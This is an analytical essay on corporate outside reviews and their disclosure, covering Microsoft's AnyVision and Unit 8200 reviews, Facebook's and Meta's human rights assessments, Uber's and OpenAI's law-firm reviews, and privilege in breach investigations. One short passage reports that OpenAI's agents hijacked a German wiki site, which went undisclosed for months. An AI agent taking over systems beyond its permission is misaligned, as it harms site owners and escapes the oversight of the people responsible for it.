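Microsoft held a minority stake in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition startup. In 2019 NBC News and other outlets reported that AnyVision was surveilling Palestinians throughout the West Bank, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision*. Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to lead an audit with a team from the law firm Covington & Burling. Biometric Update's *Former U.S. Attorney General to audit AnyVision* reported that the team planned to read documents and interview AnyVision employees and others on the ground. Microsoft said it would end the relationship if AnyVision had violated its principles.

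Microsoft and AnyVision announced the result in March 2020 in *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), published by Microsoft's venture fund, M12. They wrote that the available evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme in the West Bank, and never had. Covington therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of the facial recognition pledge that Microsoft had drawn up for its portfolio companies. Demonstrating that something never happened takes much stronger evidence than failing to substantiate a breach, but the companies presented the two as if they were equivalent.

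Covington confirmed that AnyVision's technology was used at border crossing checkpoints. Many people would object to an army scanning the faces of an occupied population there, whether or not this counts as mass surveillance. But the lawyers had to decide whether a particular programme existed, and their standard was Microsoft's own pledge. Under the Guiding Principles, they would have had to examine how the scanning affected the people passing through.

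The press immediately reported Covington's finding as if it answered a much broader question. In *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup*, O'Brien (2020) wrote for the Associated Press that Microsoft couldn't substantiate claims that the technology "is used unethically", in a sentence that also mentions the checkpoints.

Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in facial recognition companies, explaining that a minority investor does not get enough oversight or control over sensitive technology. The audit concerned what AnyVision had already done, but Microsoft also took into account that it could not control what AnyVision did next. A less charitable reading is that Microsoft got rid of an embarrassing investment while announcing that the allegations were unfounded.

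### What Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel missed

Five years later, Microsoft faced scrutiny over its own products. According to Fortune, the Associated Press reported in early 2025 that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Microsoft employees protested. The company carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding.

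Microsoft (2025) announced the results in May. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI or its cloud service, Azure, to target or harm people in the Gaza conflict, and no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The company did not name the outside firm and gave few details of the process, as Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says There's No Evidence Its Azure and AI Models Have Harmed* pointed out.

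Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. This was candid, but it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement a few paragraphs earlier that there was no evidence that Azure, its AI "or any of our other software" had harmed people. That other software includes programs running on customers' own servers, which the reviews did not cover.

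On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published an investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. The unit had been using Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). Ara's *Microsoft stores millions of Israeli spy data used to target Palestinians* reports that the journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. The journalists also reported that the archive had helped the military prepare deadly airstrikes.

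Nine days later, Microsoft announced that Covington, the firm that had audited AnyVision, would conduct a new review with help from a technical consultancy. This time the question was specifically whether an Israeli military unit was violating the terms of service by using Azure to store calls collected through mass surveillance.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had already cut off specified subscriptions, less than six weeks after announcing the review.

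It is tempting to blame the May failure on the limits Microsoft had admitted, but most of them had nothing to do with it.

| Matter | Could the May reviewers examine it? | What Covington's review added |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's use of Azure storage and AI services | Yes, through Microsoft's own records | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story |
| The contents of the stored files | No, if they followed Microsoft's rule against reading customers' content | Nothing, because the same rule applied |
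| Microsoft software on the military's own servers | No | Nothing reported; the question was about Azure |
| Other companies' clouds | No | Nothing reported; the question was about Azure |

Azure was within the scope of the May review. Covington worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and Microsoft already held records of this kind in May. Smith thanked the Guardian, saying that its sources "had information we could not access" because of promises to protect customers' privacy. IPJC (2026), a justice centre that published a shareholder proposal on the subject, correctly stresses that the newspaper identified the misuse and Microsoft's own due diligence did not. Lack of access only partly explains that failure, since Microsoft confirmed elements of the story without opening any of the ministry's files.

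The wording of the question may also partly explain why the reviewers missed the archive. Reviewers looking for evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza might not ask why a ministry needed so much storage in the Netherlands, and phone calls from the West Bank would have seemed irrelevant. But Microsoft had also said it found no breach of its terms of service. A mass surveillance archive is such a breach, and the question about harm in Gaza does not explain why the reviewers missed it.

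Employees may also have kept quiet. According to Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program*, sources told the Guardian that Microsoft's leaders worried that staff in Israel had hidden key details about their work with Unit 8200. If this second-hand account is true, the May reviewers depended on interviews with some of the people who had most reason to hold back, while the journalists had sources who wanted to talk. Microsoft has not published either outside firm's report, so outsiders can't test these explanations.

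### How the Covington review ended

The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch* (2026), relying on the Israeli business outlet Globes, reports that Microsoft dismissed the head of its Israeli branch, Alon Haimovitch, and other senior figures in May 2026 after the investigation. Shortly before the news broke, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations wrote to Microsoft asking it to release the findings.

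Microsoft closed the matter the next month with a report it wrote itself, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised improvements in five areas, including its checks before signing national security contracts, guidance for employees on acceptable use, and ways for them to raise concerns.

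Another of the five is a review of how Microsoft manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. Employees with clearances may not have felt free to describe secret work, which could be one more reason why interviews failed in May, although Microsoft does not draw that connection.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, and that Microsoft did not mention the departures in Israel. The gravest allegation, that officers had used the recorded calls to help choose whom to bomb, is still unresolved. Microsoft had instead asked Covington about storage and mass surveillance. In May 2025 Microsoft had said there was no evidence that its technology had helped to target people. It neither repeated nor withdrew that statement in the June 2026 summary.

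The focus on one unit also left out the rest of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry. In Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), deputy director Deborah Brown called the September cut-off an important first step and asked Microsoft to review all its business with Israeli authorities. The company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services.

### When a narrow scope makes sense

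A review as broad as the one Brown wanted would probably have taken much longer. Meta says that its formal HRIAs take years on average, compared with weeks or months for the quicker exercises it uses in a crisis. The India assessment took about two and a half years from commission to summary. If Microsoft had waited that long to disable Unit 8200's services, the unit could have kept using them until 2028. Disabling them let Microsoft stop its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance may have continued, because the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, according to press reports that Microsoft mentions.

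Confidentiality is also a good reason to limit a review's scope. Microsoft refused to read its customer's files under a rule that also protects hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties that keep their data on Azure, though the refusal looks convenient in this case. If the company opened customers' files whenever someone made an allegation, nobody could safely store sensitive data there. But without reading the files, Microsoft could not establish what was in the recordings or how officers used them.

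Narrow questions are also easier to answer. A lawyer can check billing records and emails to find out whether a unit's use of storage breaks the terms of service. Deciding whether Microsoft is complicit in abuses would take an agreed definition of complicity and extensive knowledge of what the military did, and the answer might still end up in court.

A narrow scope works best when someone outside the company has already made a specific allegation and the reviewers can reach evidence that would confirm or refute it. Covington's 2025 review met both conditions, largely because of the Guardian's reporting. When nobody yet knows what went wrong, a company that sets a narrow scope is guessing where to look, and it will guess badly if it has misunderstood the problem. A narrow scope is even harder to justify if the company changes the scope after seeing a draft, as rights groups accused Facebook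 of doing in India.

A narrow review that confirms a violation gives the company enough to act on immediately. If the reviewers find no violation, the company has an answer to that one allegation and should claim no more. The company can also start with a narrow review and widen the scope later. Microsoft partly did this when it asked Covington, after the factual review, to suggest improvements to its processes. But it has not reported any search for similar misuse by other customers.

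## Who gets to read the findings?

Microsoft has not published Covington's report on Unit 8200, so the public knows the findings only as the company chose to describe them. Other companies have released much more. This table lists forms of disclosure by how much they let outsiders check, from most to least.

| Form | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and what the reviewer left out | Facebook in Myanmar (2018) |
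| Redacted report | The same, except where the company removed text | METR on AI research at Anthropic (2026) |
| Reviewer's summary | The reviewer's main conclusions, with little of the evidence | Facebook in Cambodia (2020) |
| Recommendations only | What the reviewer wanted to change, which hints at what had gone wrong | Uber (2017) |
| Company statement | Whether the company's account fits other public facts | Meta in India (2022), OpenAI (2024) |
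| Nothing | Only what leaks, lawsuits and journalists bring out | Hard to give, since the review itself may be secret |

How much of an assessment a company publishes is a poor guide to how harsh the reviewer was. Two of the summaries Facebook released in 2020 were harsher on the company than BSR's full report on Myanmar.

### Facebook's three country summaries

In 2018 Facebook commissioned human rights impact assessments for Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia. On 12 May 2020 it published only an executive summary of each assessment, along with its own response. Sissons and Warofka (2020), in *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia*, described this as releasing "the findings". BSR, which assessed Cambodia, said its summary came from a longer report with "supporting evidence, and context".

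The Cambodia summary is good enough for tracking promises, since it lists all 22 of BSR's recommendations and some are easy to check, such as bringing Facebook's fact-checking programme to the country. The summary is much less useful for learning what happened. BSR said it would cover both actual and potential harms, but for five of the seven rights it discussed, it gave only examples of what the harm "may include". Privacy violations, for instance, may include hackers stealing private information, but a reader can't tell whether BSR found any cases of this, or how many.

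Article One, a human rights consultancy, assessed the other two countries, Sri Lanka and Indonesia, and was more direct. *Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's Facebook releases findings of independent human rights impact assessments (2020)* reproduces its main conclusions. Article One found that Facebook's platform had contributed to spreading rumours and hate speech in Sri Lanka, which may have led to violence against Muslims. Most of the civil society groups it consulted had tried to warn the company. In Indonesia, it found that algorithms designed to drive engagement, whether or not a post was true, may have made the harm worse. Facebook had since phased those algorithms out. Article One suggested that Facebook consider a public apology in Indonesia. Facebook did apologise for the harm in Sri Lanka.

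Article One went further than BSR had in Myanmar, both on the algorithms and on Facebook's responsibility. But readers who doubt its conclusion about the algorithms cannot see the evidence for it.

The summaries also came late. Article One did its research in Sri Lanka in August and September 2018, about twenty months before publication. Facebook blamed the delay on later unrest in the country and on the work of dealing with the harms. Meanwhile, Sri Lanka and Indonesia both held national elections. Article One recommended that Facebook prepare more carefully for elections in Indonesia, but the public didn't see this advice until a year after the vote. Facebook may have acted on it in time, but until then nobody outside the company could ask whether it had.

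It is unclear who was responsible for the delay in the Cambodia assessment. Sissons and Warofka dated BSR's work to late 2018 and early 2019, but BSR said the work ended in December 2019, a year after it had done most of its research.

Facebook pointed out that there is no standard format for disclosure, and called its summaries an "unusually transparent step". That was fair, since most companies publish nothing similar, but Facebook had published the full Myanmar report eighteen months earlier.

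### Uber's recommendations without findings

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging harassment, discrimination and retaliation at the company. The next day Uber hired the lawyers Eric Holder and Tammy Albarrán of Covington. A special committee of Uber's board asked them to evaluate the workplace in light of Fowler's allegations, the policies meant to prevent such conduct, and ways for the company to act on its commitment to diversity. Covington interviewed over 200 current and former employees, searched databases holding more than 3 million documents, and had a consultancy run anonymous online focus groups.

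That June, Uber released a 13-page document, according to *10 Things You Need to Know From Eric Holder's Uber Report* (Marinova, 2017). The document opens with a page on how Covington worked, and the rest is recommendations. Covington's conclusions had gone to the special committee.

Readers can guess at some of the conclusions from the recommendations. Covington recommended that employees at every level submit receipts before Uber reimbursed them, so presumably some had been reimbursed without doing so. It told the board to consider taking some responsibilities away from Travis Kalanick, the chief executive. It wanted Uber to adopt a zero-tolerance policy on harassment that made no exception for "high performers", and to drop corporate values, such as "Always Be Hustlin'", that were redundant or that people had used to justify bad behaviour.

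This is more than many companies would admit, but it doesn't answer the committee's first question. Readers cannot find out whether Fowler's allegations were true, which managers knew about them, or how many similar complaints Uber had received. One recommendation is only that the human resources department take the "employment actions" that the board had delegated to it. Protecting employees' privacy is a good reason to leave out names, but not to leave out the number of complaints that Uber had mishandled.

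### What OpenAI published about the WilmerHale review

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later the company agreed to take Altman back. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of that deal, then oversaw an outside review. According to OpenAI (2023), they interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale.

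In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words from the board's special committee, not from WilmerHale. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. They found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" with him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

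OpenAI did not explain why the trust had broken down. The lawyers concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, which means the directors really did believe Altman had not been candid. The summary does not include a judgment on whether they were right. The phrase "did not mandate removal" settles little, since a chief executive can behave quite badly without forcing a board to fire them. OpenAI also did not list the "management and governance issues" that WilmerHale had evaluated.

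There may be no report to release. In April 2026, Tech Brew reported that an investigation by The New Yorker had found the review produced no written report. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it describes WilmerHale briefing the committee several times but doesn't mention a document.

More came out when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial in 2026 over its shift towards profit. Helen Toner testified that she and other directors had dismissed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". He later regretted his part in the dismissal and signed a letter asking for Altman's return. Both witnesses were on one side of the dispute,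 so their testimony doesn't prove that Altman lied, but it does show that OpenAI's phrase "breakdown in trust" covered specific complaints about his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with later accounts. According to Tech Brew, the directors acted over allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols. WilmerHale could still be right if the directors were bothered by the deception and not by any danger from the products, but outsiders can't tell without the firm's evidence.

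Musk tried to keep the review out of the trial. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), his lawyers argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting what they could find out about the review's scope and independence. The judge mostly agreed in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge also excluded OpenAI's press release about the results, because testing such claims would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation.

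The judge was protecting the jury from unfair evidence and did not criticise WilmerHale's work. But the public had been in the same position since 2024, knowing that a respected firm had done the work but unable to test it. The trial didn't resolve the matter either, because the jury sided with OpenAI on a question of timing and never reached the underlying allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

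### When a company publishes nothing

If a company stays silent about an incident, outsiders may not know to ask about it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months, and the public found out only when independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

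Employees can fill some of the gap, but they risk being fired. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Exactly what they shared is not known, and it may have had nothing to do with any incident. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who explained that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to the press or private organisations. An employee who thinks a published summary is misleading can therefore lose their job for showing the full version to a journalist or a private organisation.

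### Why a lawyer hires the investigator

Legal privilege explains much of this secrecy, and data breaches offer the clearest examples of how it works because the victims often sue.

Suppose hackers steal a retailer's customer records. The retailer expects lawsuits, so it calls an outside law firm before it calls a security firm. Lawyers now lead the investigation at nearly half of all companies, according to Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift*. The law firm hires the security firm under a contract stating that the technical work will help the lawyers advise their client. The investigators send their findings to the lawyers, who decide what to pass on. When customers sue and ask for the report, the retailer refuses.

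In the United States the retailer has two arguments for withholding the findings. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and it can extend to an expert whom the lawyer needs in order to understand the client's problem, much as a lawyer might need an interpreter. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. This protection is weaker because a judge can order disclosure of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

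Neither argument protects the underlying facts, so the customers' lawyers can still question the retailer's engineers under oath and demand the server logs. But they have to repeat the analysis at their own expense, possibly after some of the evidence has gone, and people who are not suing get neither the facts nor the analysis.

Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can waive it. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, published its outside lawyers' report on a 2023 crash. So a company that says it cannot release a law firm's findings usually can, but prefers not to.

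### Four companies that lost the argument

A company that has been hacked needs to know how it happened, even if nobody ever sues. Courts have relied on this reasoning to order companies to hand over their reports.

In 2019 a hacker obtained the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant, and after the breach its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same services. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia asked whether Mandiant had written its report because of the expected litigation, and whether it would have written something substantially similar anyway. The bank could not show that Mandiant wouldn't have. It had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business-critical expenses rather than its legal budget, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

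The law firm Clark Hill made a cleverer argument when Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident and former client, sued it after hackers took his files. It claimed to have run two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one, by the consultancy Duff & Phelps, for its lawyers. The retailer Target had won with a similar arrangement in 2015. In 2021 a federal court in Washington applied much the same test as in Capital One, asking whether Clark Hill would have commissioned such a report in the ordinary course of business. The court found little sign that the first investigation had looked into the cause of the breach. Clark Hill had also used the supposedly legal report for other purposes, and had shared it with IT staff and the FBI. The court rejected attorney-client privilege too, because the firm had wanted security advice rather than legal advice.

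Later that year Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, also lost in federal court there. For work-product protection, Rutter's had to have expected litigation when its lawyers hired Kroll, another investigations firm, and to have wanted the report for that reason. But under its contract, Kroll was to find out whether intruders had compromised any data, and the company's own witness did not recall having lawsuits in mind. For attorney-client privilege, the main purpose had to be legal advice, but Kroll had supplied facts.

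Australian courts consider a document's "dominant purpose" when deciding whether it is legally privileged. After a 2022 breach exposed the data of millions of customers, the telecoms company Optus hired the consultancy Deloitte to investigate. Optus told the public that the review would help it understand what had happened and prevent a recurrence. When customers sued, Optus argued that the review's dominant purpose had been legal. The Federal Court rejected this argument in November 2023, partly because of Optus's public statements, and an appeal court agreed in May 2024.

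From a lawyer's point of view, Optus's mistake was to use one review both to win back trust and to inform its lawyers. A company that announces an outside review for the first reason makes it harder to argue later that the review was mainly for legal advice. This helps people who want openness, but a company can also respond by announcing less. The people suing won in these cases, and a court that orders a company to give its opponents a report can still forbid them to show it to anyone else.

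### What lawyers tell investigators not to write down

Capital One lost partly because so many employees had read the report. A cautious lawyer will conclude that fewer people should read the next one, even if that excludes some of the people who have to fix the problem.

In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) studied how lawyers and insurers influence the response to cyberattacks. They interviewed 69 experts, analysed data on commercial relationships between the firms involved, and held an online workshop to check their results. They found that insurers send work to a small number of response firms, push down the fees, and appoint lawyers to direct the investigators. They also found that these lawyers often add contractual and communication steps that slow the response. The lawyers advise investigators not to write down how to fix the problem or produce a formal report, and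 they restrict access to any documents that exist.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) made the legal case against these practices in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators to make no recommendations. Lawyers also sometimes preferred a security firm that did not know the client's network, because hiring the usual firm looks like ordinary business. One interviewee said that "the trajectory of the law is doing a disservice to cybersecurity", The Stack reported.

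The two papers share three authors, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Interviews also can't show how often lawyers give this advice, or how many later breaches a written report would have prevented. Some of the investigators may resent taking orders from lawyers. But Woods told The Stack that the practice is much less common in Britain, where litigation over breaches matters less. That is only one researcher's impression, but it is what we would expect if fear of lawsuits causes the practice.

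Leaving a commissioned assessment's recommendations unwritten does more than limit disclosure. Nobody can check whether the company carried them out, and its own staff may have forgotten them two years later. If WilmerHale did report to OpenAI's directors only orally, it may have done so to avoid a written record, but none of the published accounts explain the choice.

### When secrecy is justified

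Companies can plausibly argue for keeping interviews private, because employees may speak more freely to a lawyer who promises confidentiality than to someone who will publish what they say. The argument is less convincing for written findings, because the research on data breaches suggests that lawyers trying to preserve secrecy leave a less complete written record. A reviewer can also keep an interview confidential and publish the conclusion, as BSR did in Myanmar.

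Publication can hurt the people a report is about. That risk is the best defence of Facebook's Cambodia summary, and a better one than Facebook gave. Cambodian authorities had arrested people for posting, sharing or even liking content on Facebook, and BSR had consulted only around 35 people. Even without names, the details in a full report might have let officials work out who had spoken to BSR. The danger is smaller for a report about a company's own decisions, where most of the witnesses are employees and the main risk is embarrassment or a lawsuit.

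A company also needs to withhold the details of a security flaw, but it can usually publish them once engineers have fixed it. Some attack methods still work against other companies' systems after that, so a reviewer may have to describe them only in general terms.

Trade secrets are harder for outsiders to judge, because normally only the company knows what a competitor could do with the information. AI companies have asked for broad rights to remove such material. A company may have good reason to hide how it trains a model, but that reason does not apply to when managers first learned that the model was misbehaving.

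In the India case, ARTICLE 19 said Meta should redact the dangerous details and release the rest. The same answer applies to these arguments. A company that relies on one of them should be able to say which passages it removed and why.

### Publishing the facts and keeping the advice

One remedy is to separate the facts from the legal advice at the start. The reviewer writes a factual annex for publication, with a timeline, the causes, the evidence examined and any requests the company refused. The lawyers' opinion on who might be liable stays private. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts anyway, so the company gives up less than it might seem to. Company lawyers will probably still resist, because the annex would save the company's opponents a lot of work.

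Legislators could make it easier for companies to publish such reports by limiting how courts use them. Under US law, people who sue for damages after a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence. The board can therefore publish its conclusions without deciding anyone's lawsuit. A similar rule for AI incidents would disadvantage victims, who would have to prove the cause themselves, so it would make sense only if companies had to publish in return.

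A company could also give a regulator the full report and the public a shorter version. The regulator could then check that the short version is fair and read the parts that are too dangerous to publish. But in the United States, sharing a privileged document with a government agency can destroy the privilege, and Capital One's disclosure to four regulators did not help its case. Congress lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else, and AI companies would need a similar rule. The public would still have to trust someone else's reading of the full report, although a regulator does not depend on the company for its next contract.

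When a company writes the summary itself, the easiest remedy is for the reviewer to read it before publication and sign a statement that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important. This requires no new law. WilmerHale could have done this for OpenAI in a sentence, and so could Foley Hoag for Meta's four pages on India. If the terms of reference promised a signature, a refusal to sign would also warn the public that the summary may be inaccurate or incomplete.

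## Do companies carry out the recommendations?

When a reviewer's recommendations are public, outsiders can ask what became of them, and the company can often say how many it has carried out. Meta (2025) announced, for example, that it had "fully implemented" 16 of the 21 recommendations in a review of its conduct in Israel and Palestine. This is a much weaker claim than saying that Meta had fixed most of the problems.

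A recommendation can pass through four stages: the company accepts it, the company reports having done it, an outsider verifies that report, and someone shows that the harm has fallen. Most published figures cover only the first two stages. Suppose a reviewer tells a social media company to hire more moderators who speak Arabic. The company can promise to hire them and later announce that it has, and an outsider could check this against staffing records. To show that the hiring worked, someone would have to measure whether moderators make fewer mistakes with Arabic posts than they did before.

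### What BSR found in Israel and Palestine

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts were increasing. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to hear appeals against its content decisions, then called for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias.

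Meta gave the review to BSR, which had also done its Myanmar study, and published the results in September 2022. The review covered only May 2021, and Meta described it as rapid due diligence, not a full human rights impact assessment. It went further than the Myanmar study in one way, by examining how Meta enforced its rules. BSR looked at internal data and individual cases, and interviewed Meta's staff and people on both sides of the conflict.

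BSR found over-enforcement (removing harmless posts or wrongly penalising accounts) and under-enforcement (leaving up posts that break the rules) in both Arabic and Hebrew. Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew apparently had more under-enforcement. Meta had a classifier (an algorithm that flags likely violations) for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta may have sent posts in that dialect to reviewers who did not understand it.

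When Meta removed a post, the user could also receive a "strike" that made the account less visible, and a mistaken strike stayed in place unless the user appealed. The best-known error hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. A worker at an outsourced provider had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags.

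BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta, but it did find several instances of unintentional bias, where a rule that looks neutral affects some people more than others. For instance, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations relied partly on US terrorism designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslims. The policy banned praise of Hamas, even for its actions as the government of Gaza, and the penalties were steep. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rules when discussing their own politics.

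Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups commended the publication of BSR's report, but the report gave them no baseline for measuring any later improvement. Nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so BSR could not say how many Meta should have removed. BSR also withheld the internal figures because it did not consider them reliable enough to disclose.

### Meta's answers to the 21 recommendations

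Meta (2022) answered each recommendation on the day the report came out, and published three updates over the next three years.

| Meta's answer in 2022 | Number | Example | Position in 2025, according to Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will implement | 10 | Keep working on a Hebrew classifier | 9 implemented, 1 in progress |
| Will implement in part | 4 | Add staff to the channels for urgent reports | 3 implemented, 1 dropped |
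| Studying feasibility | 6 | Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | 4 implemented, 2 dropped |
| Refused | 1 | Fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media | Still refused |

Meta later reported that it had carried out four of the six recommendations it had marked "studying feasibility". But it has still not finished another recommendation, which it had accepted outright. BSR asked Meta to disclose how many reports governments make about posts that are legal but may break Meta's rules, and three years later Meta was still building the systems to count them.

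The total of 16 includes four measures that Meta said it already had in place when it first answered. Meta (2024) had counted only ten as implemented. Over the following year it completed two more and, as it explained in a footnote, moved the four earlier measures into the "fully implemented" column. Meta also defines "complete" as "full or partial implementation" of its commitments, which is hard to reconcile with the heading "fully implemented". For example, BSR wanted more staff and resources for the channels through which trusted organisations report urgent problems. Meta marked this complete after clarifying what the channels were for and providing better reporting tools, which it called "in line with the spirit of the recommendation", but it did not mention extra staff.

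BSR's wording is partly to blame. Five of the 21 recommendations begin with "Review" or "Assess", so a company could satisfy most of their terms through internal discussion alone. Meta (2023) marked one of these complete after reviewing its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations, before any new policy existed.

In that case Meta did make changes that address causes BSR had identified. In January 2024 it replaced the ban on praise with a narrower ban on "glorification", and it later allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. In November 2024 it launched a system that directs Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this system to reduce errors, but its 2025 update doesn't include error rates from before or after the launch.

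One of the recommendations that Meta dropped would have produced outcome data. BSR had found that Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021, because it did not track hate speech by the group targeted. BSR recommended a way to track this. Meta studied the idea for almost three years, then dropped it, citing limited resources and its "evolving company landscape".

### Human Rights Watch's check from outside

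Meta wrote all its updates itself. The closest thing to outside verification was a report Meta had not asked for, Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). During the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, Human Rights Watch researchers asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for evidence that social media companies had censored posts about Israel and Palestine. They received 1,285 reports by 28 November. After excluding posts that might incite violence and cases with too little evidence, they had 1,050 from Facebook and Instagram.

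Of these, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel. Besides removing content, Meta had suspended accounts, blocked features such as commenting, and apparently reduced the visibility of some posts without telling the people who wrote them. In more than 300 cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal. This is especially troubling because BSR had found that mistaken strikes last until someone appeals. Human Rights Watch concluded that Meta had not kept its promises.

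The study is good evidence that Meta was still making many of the mistakes BSR had described. It cannot show how common they were, because people volunteered their cases and nobody knows how many similar posts Meta left alone. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that its sample does not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, so the ratio of 1,049 to one does not measure bias. The sample also does not support the group's statement that the problem had "grown only more acute", because there was no comparable count from 2021.

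The researchers were also testing a partly finished programme, since Meta had not yet narrowed its policy on praise or launched the dialect system. Most of the posts were in English, so they give little evidence of whether Meta had improved its handling of Arabic and Hebrew. Still, two years had passed since the crisis and one since Meta made its commitments, and users caught up in a new war already needed the changes.

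### Facebook's civil rights audit

Meta, then called Facebook, had been through a longer review in the United States. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, began a civil rights audit of the company in May 2018, at the urging of civil rights groups and members of Congress. Megan Cacace led a supporting team from the law firm Relman Colfax. The auditors consulted over 100 civil rights organisations, whose concerns shaped the audit's topics, including voting, hate speech, advertising and algorithmic bias. The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app.

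When the audit began, Facebook had not promised to publish anything, and its top managers were not actively involved. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reports that pressure from advocates changed both. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, took charge of the work, and Facebook published reports in December 2018, June 2019 and July 2020.

The audit lasted two years, so the auditors could revisit promises Facebook had made earlier. In their final report, they credited Facebook with wider rules against voter suppression, a new policy against interference in the census, and a commitment to hire a vice president for civil rights. They also covered restrictions on targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or zip code, which Facebook had accepted to settle civil rights lawsuits. This was closer to verification than anything that followed BSR's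 review, although the auditors relied on the company for some details, such as how often its civil rights task force met.

The auditors harshly criticized several decisions that Facebook's leaders made during the audit. In September 2019 the company announced that it would continue to exempt politicians from fact-checking. A month later Mark Zuckerberg gave a speech that, in Murphy's view, elevated "a selective view of free expression" above the company's other values. In May 2020 Facebook left up three posts by President Trump. The auditors believed two of them facilitated voter suppression, the third spread hateful or violent speech, and all three clearly broke Facebook's rules. They argued this to the company but failed to persuade it. They called the decisions "devastating" and thought executives had not sought enough advice from civil rights experts.

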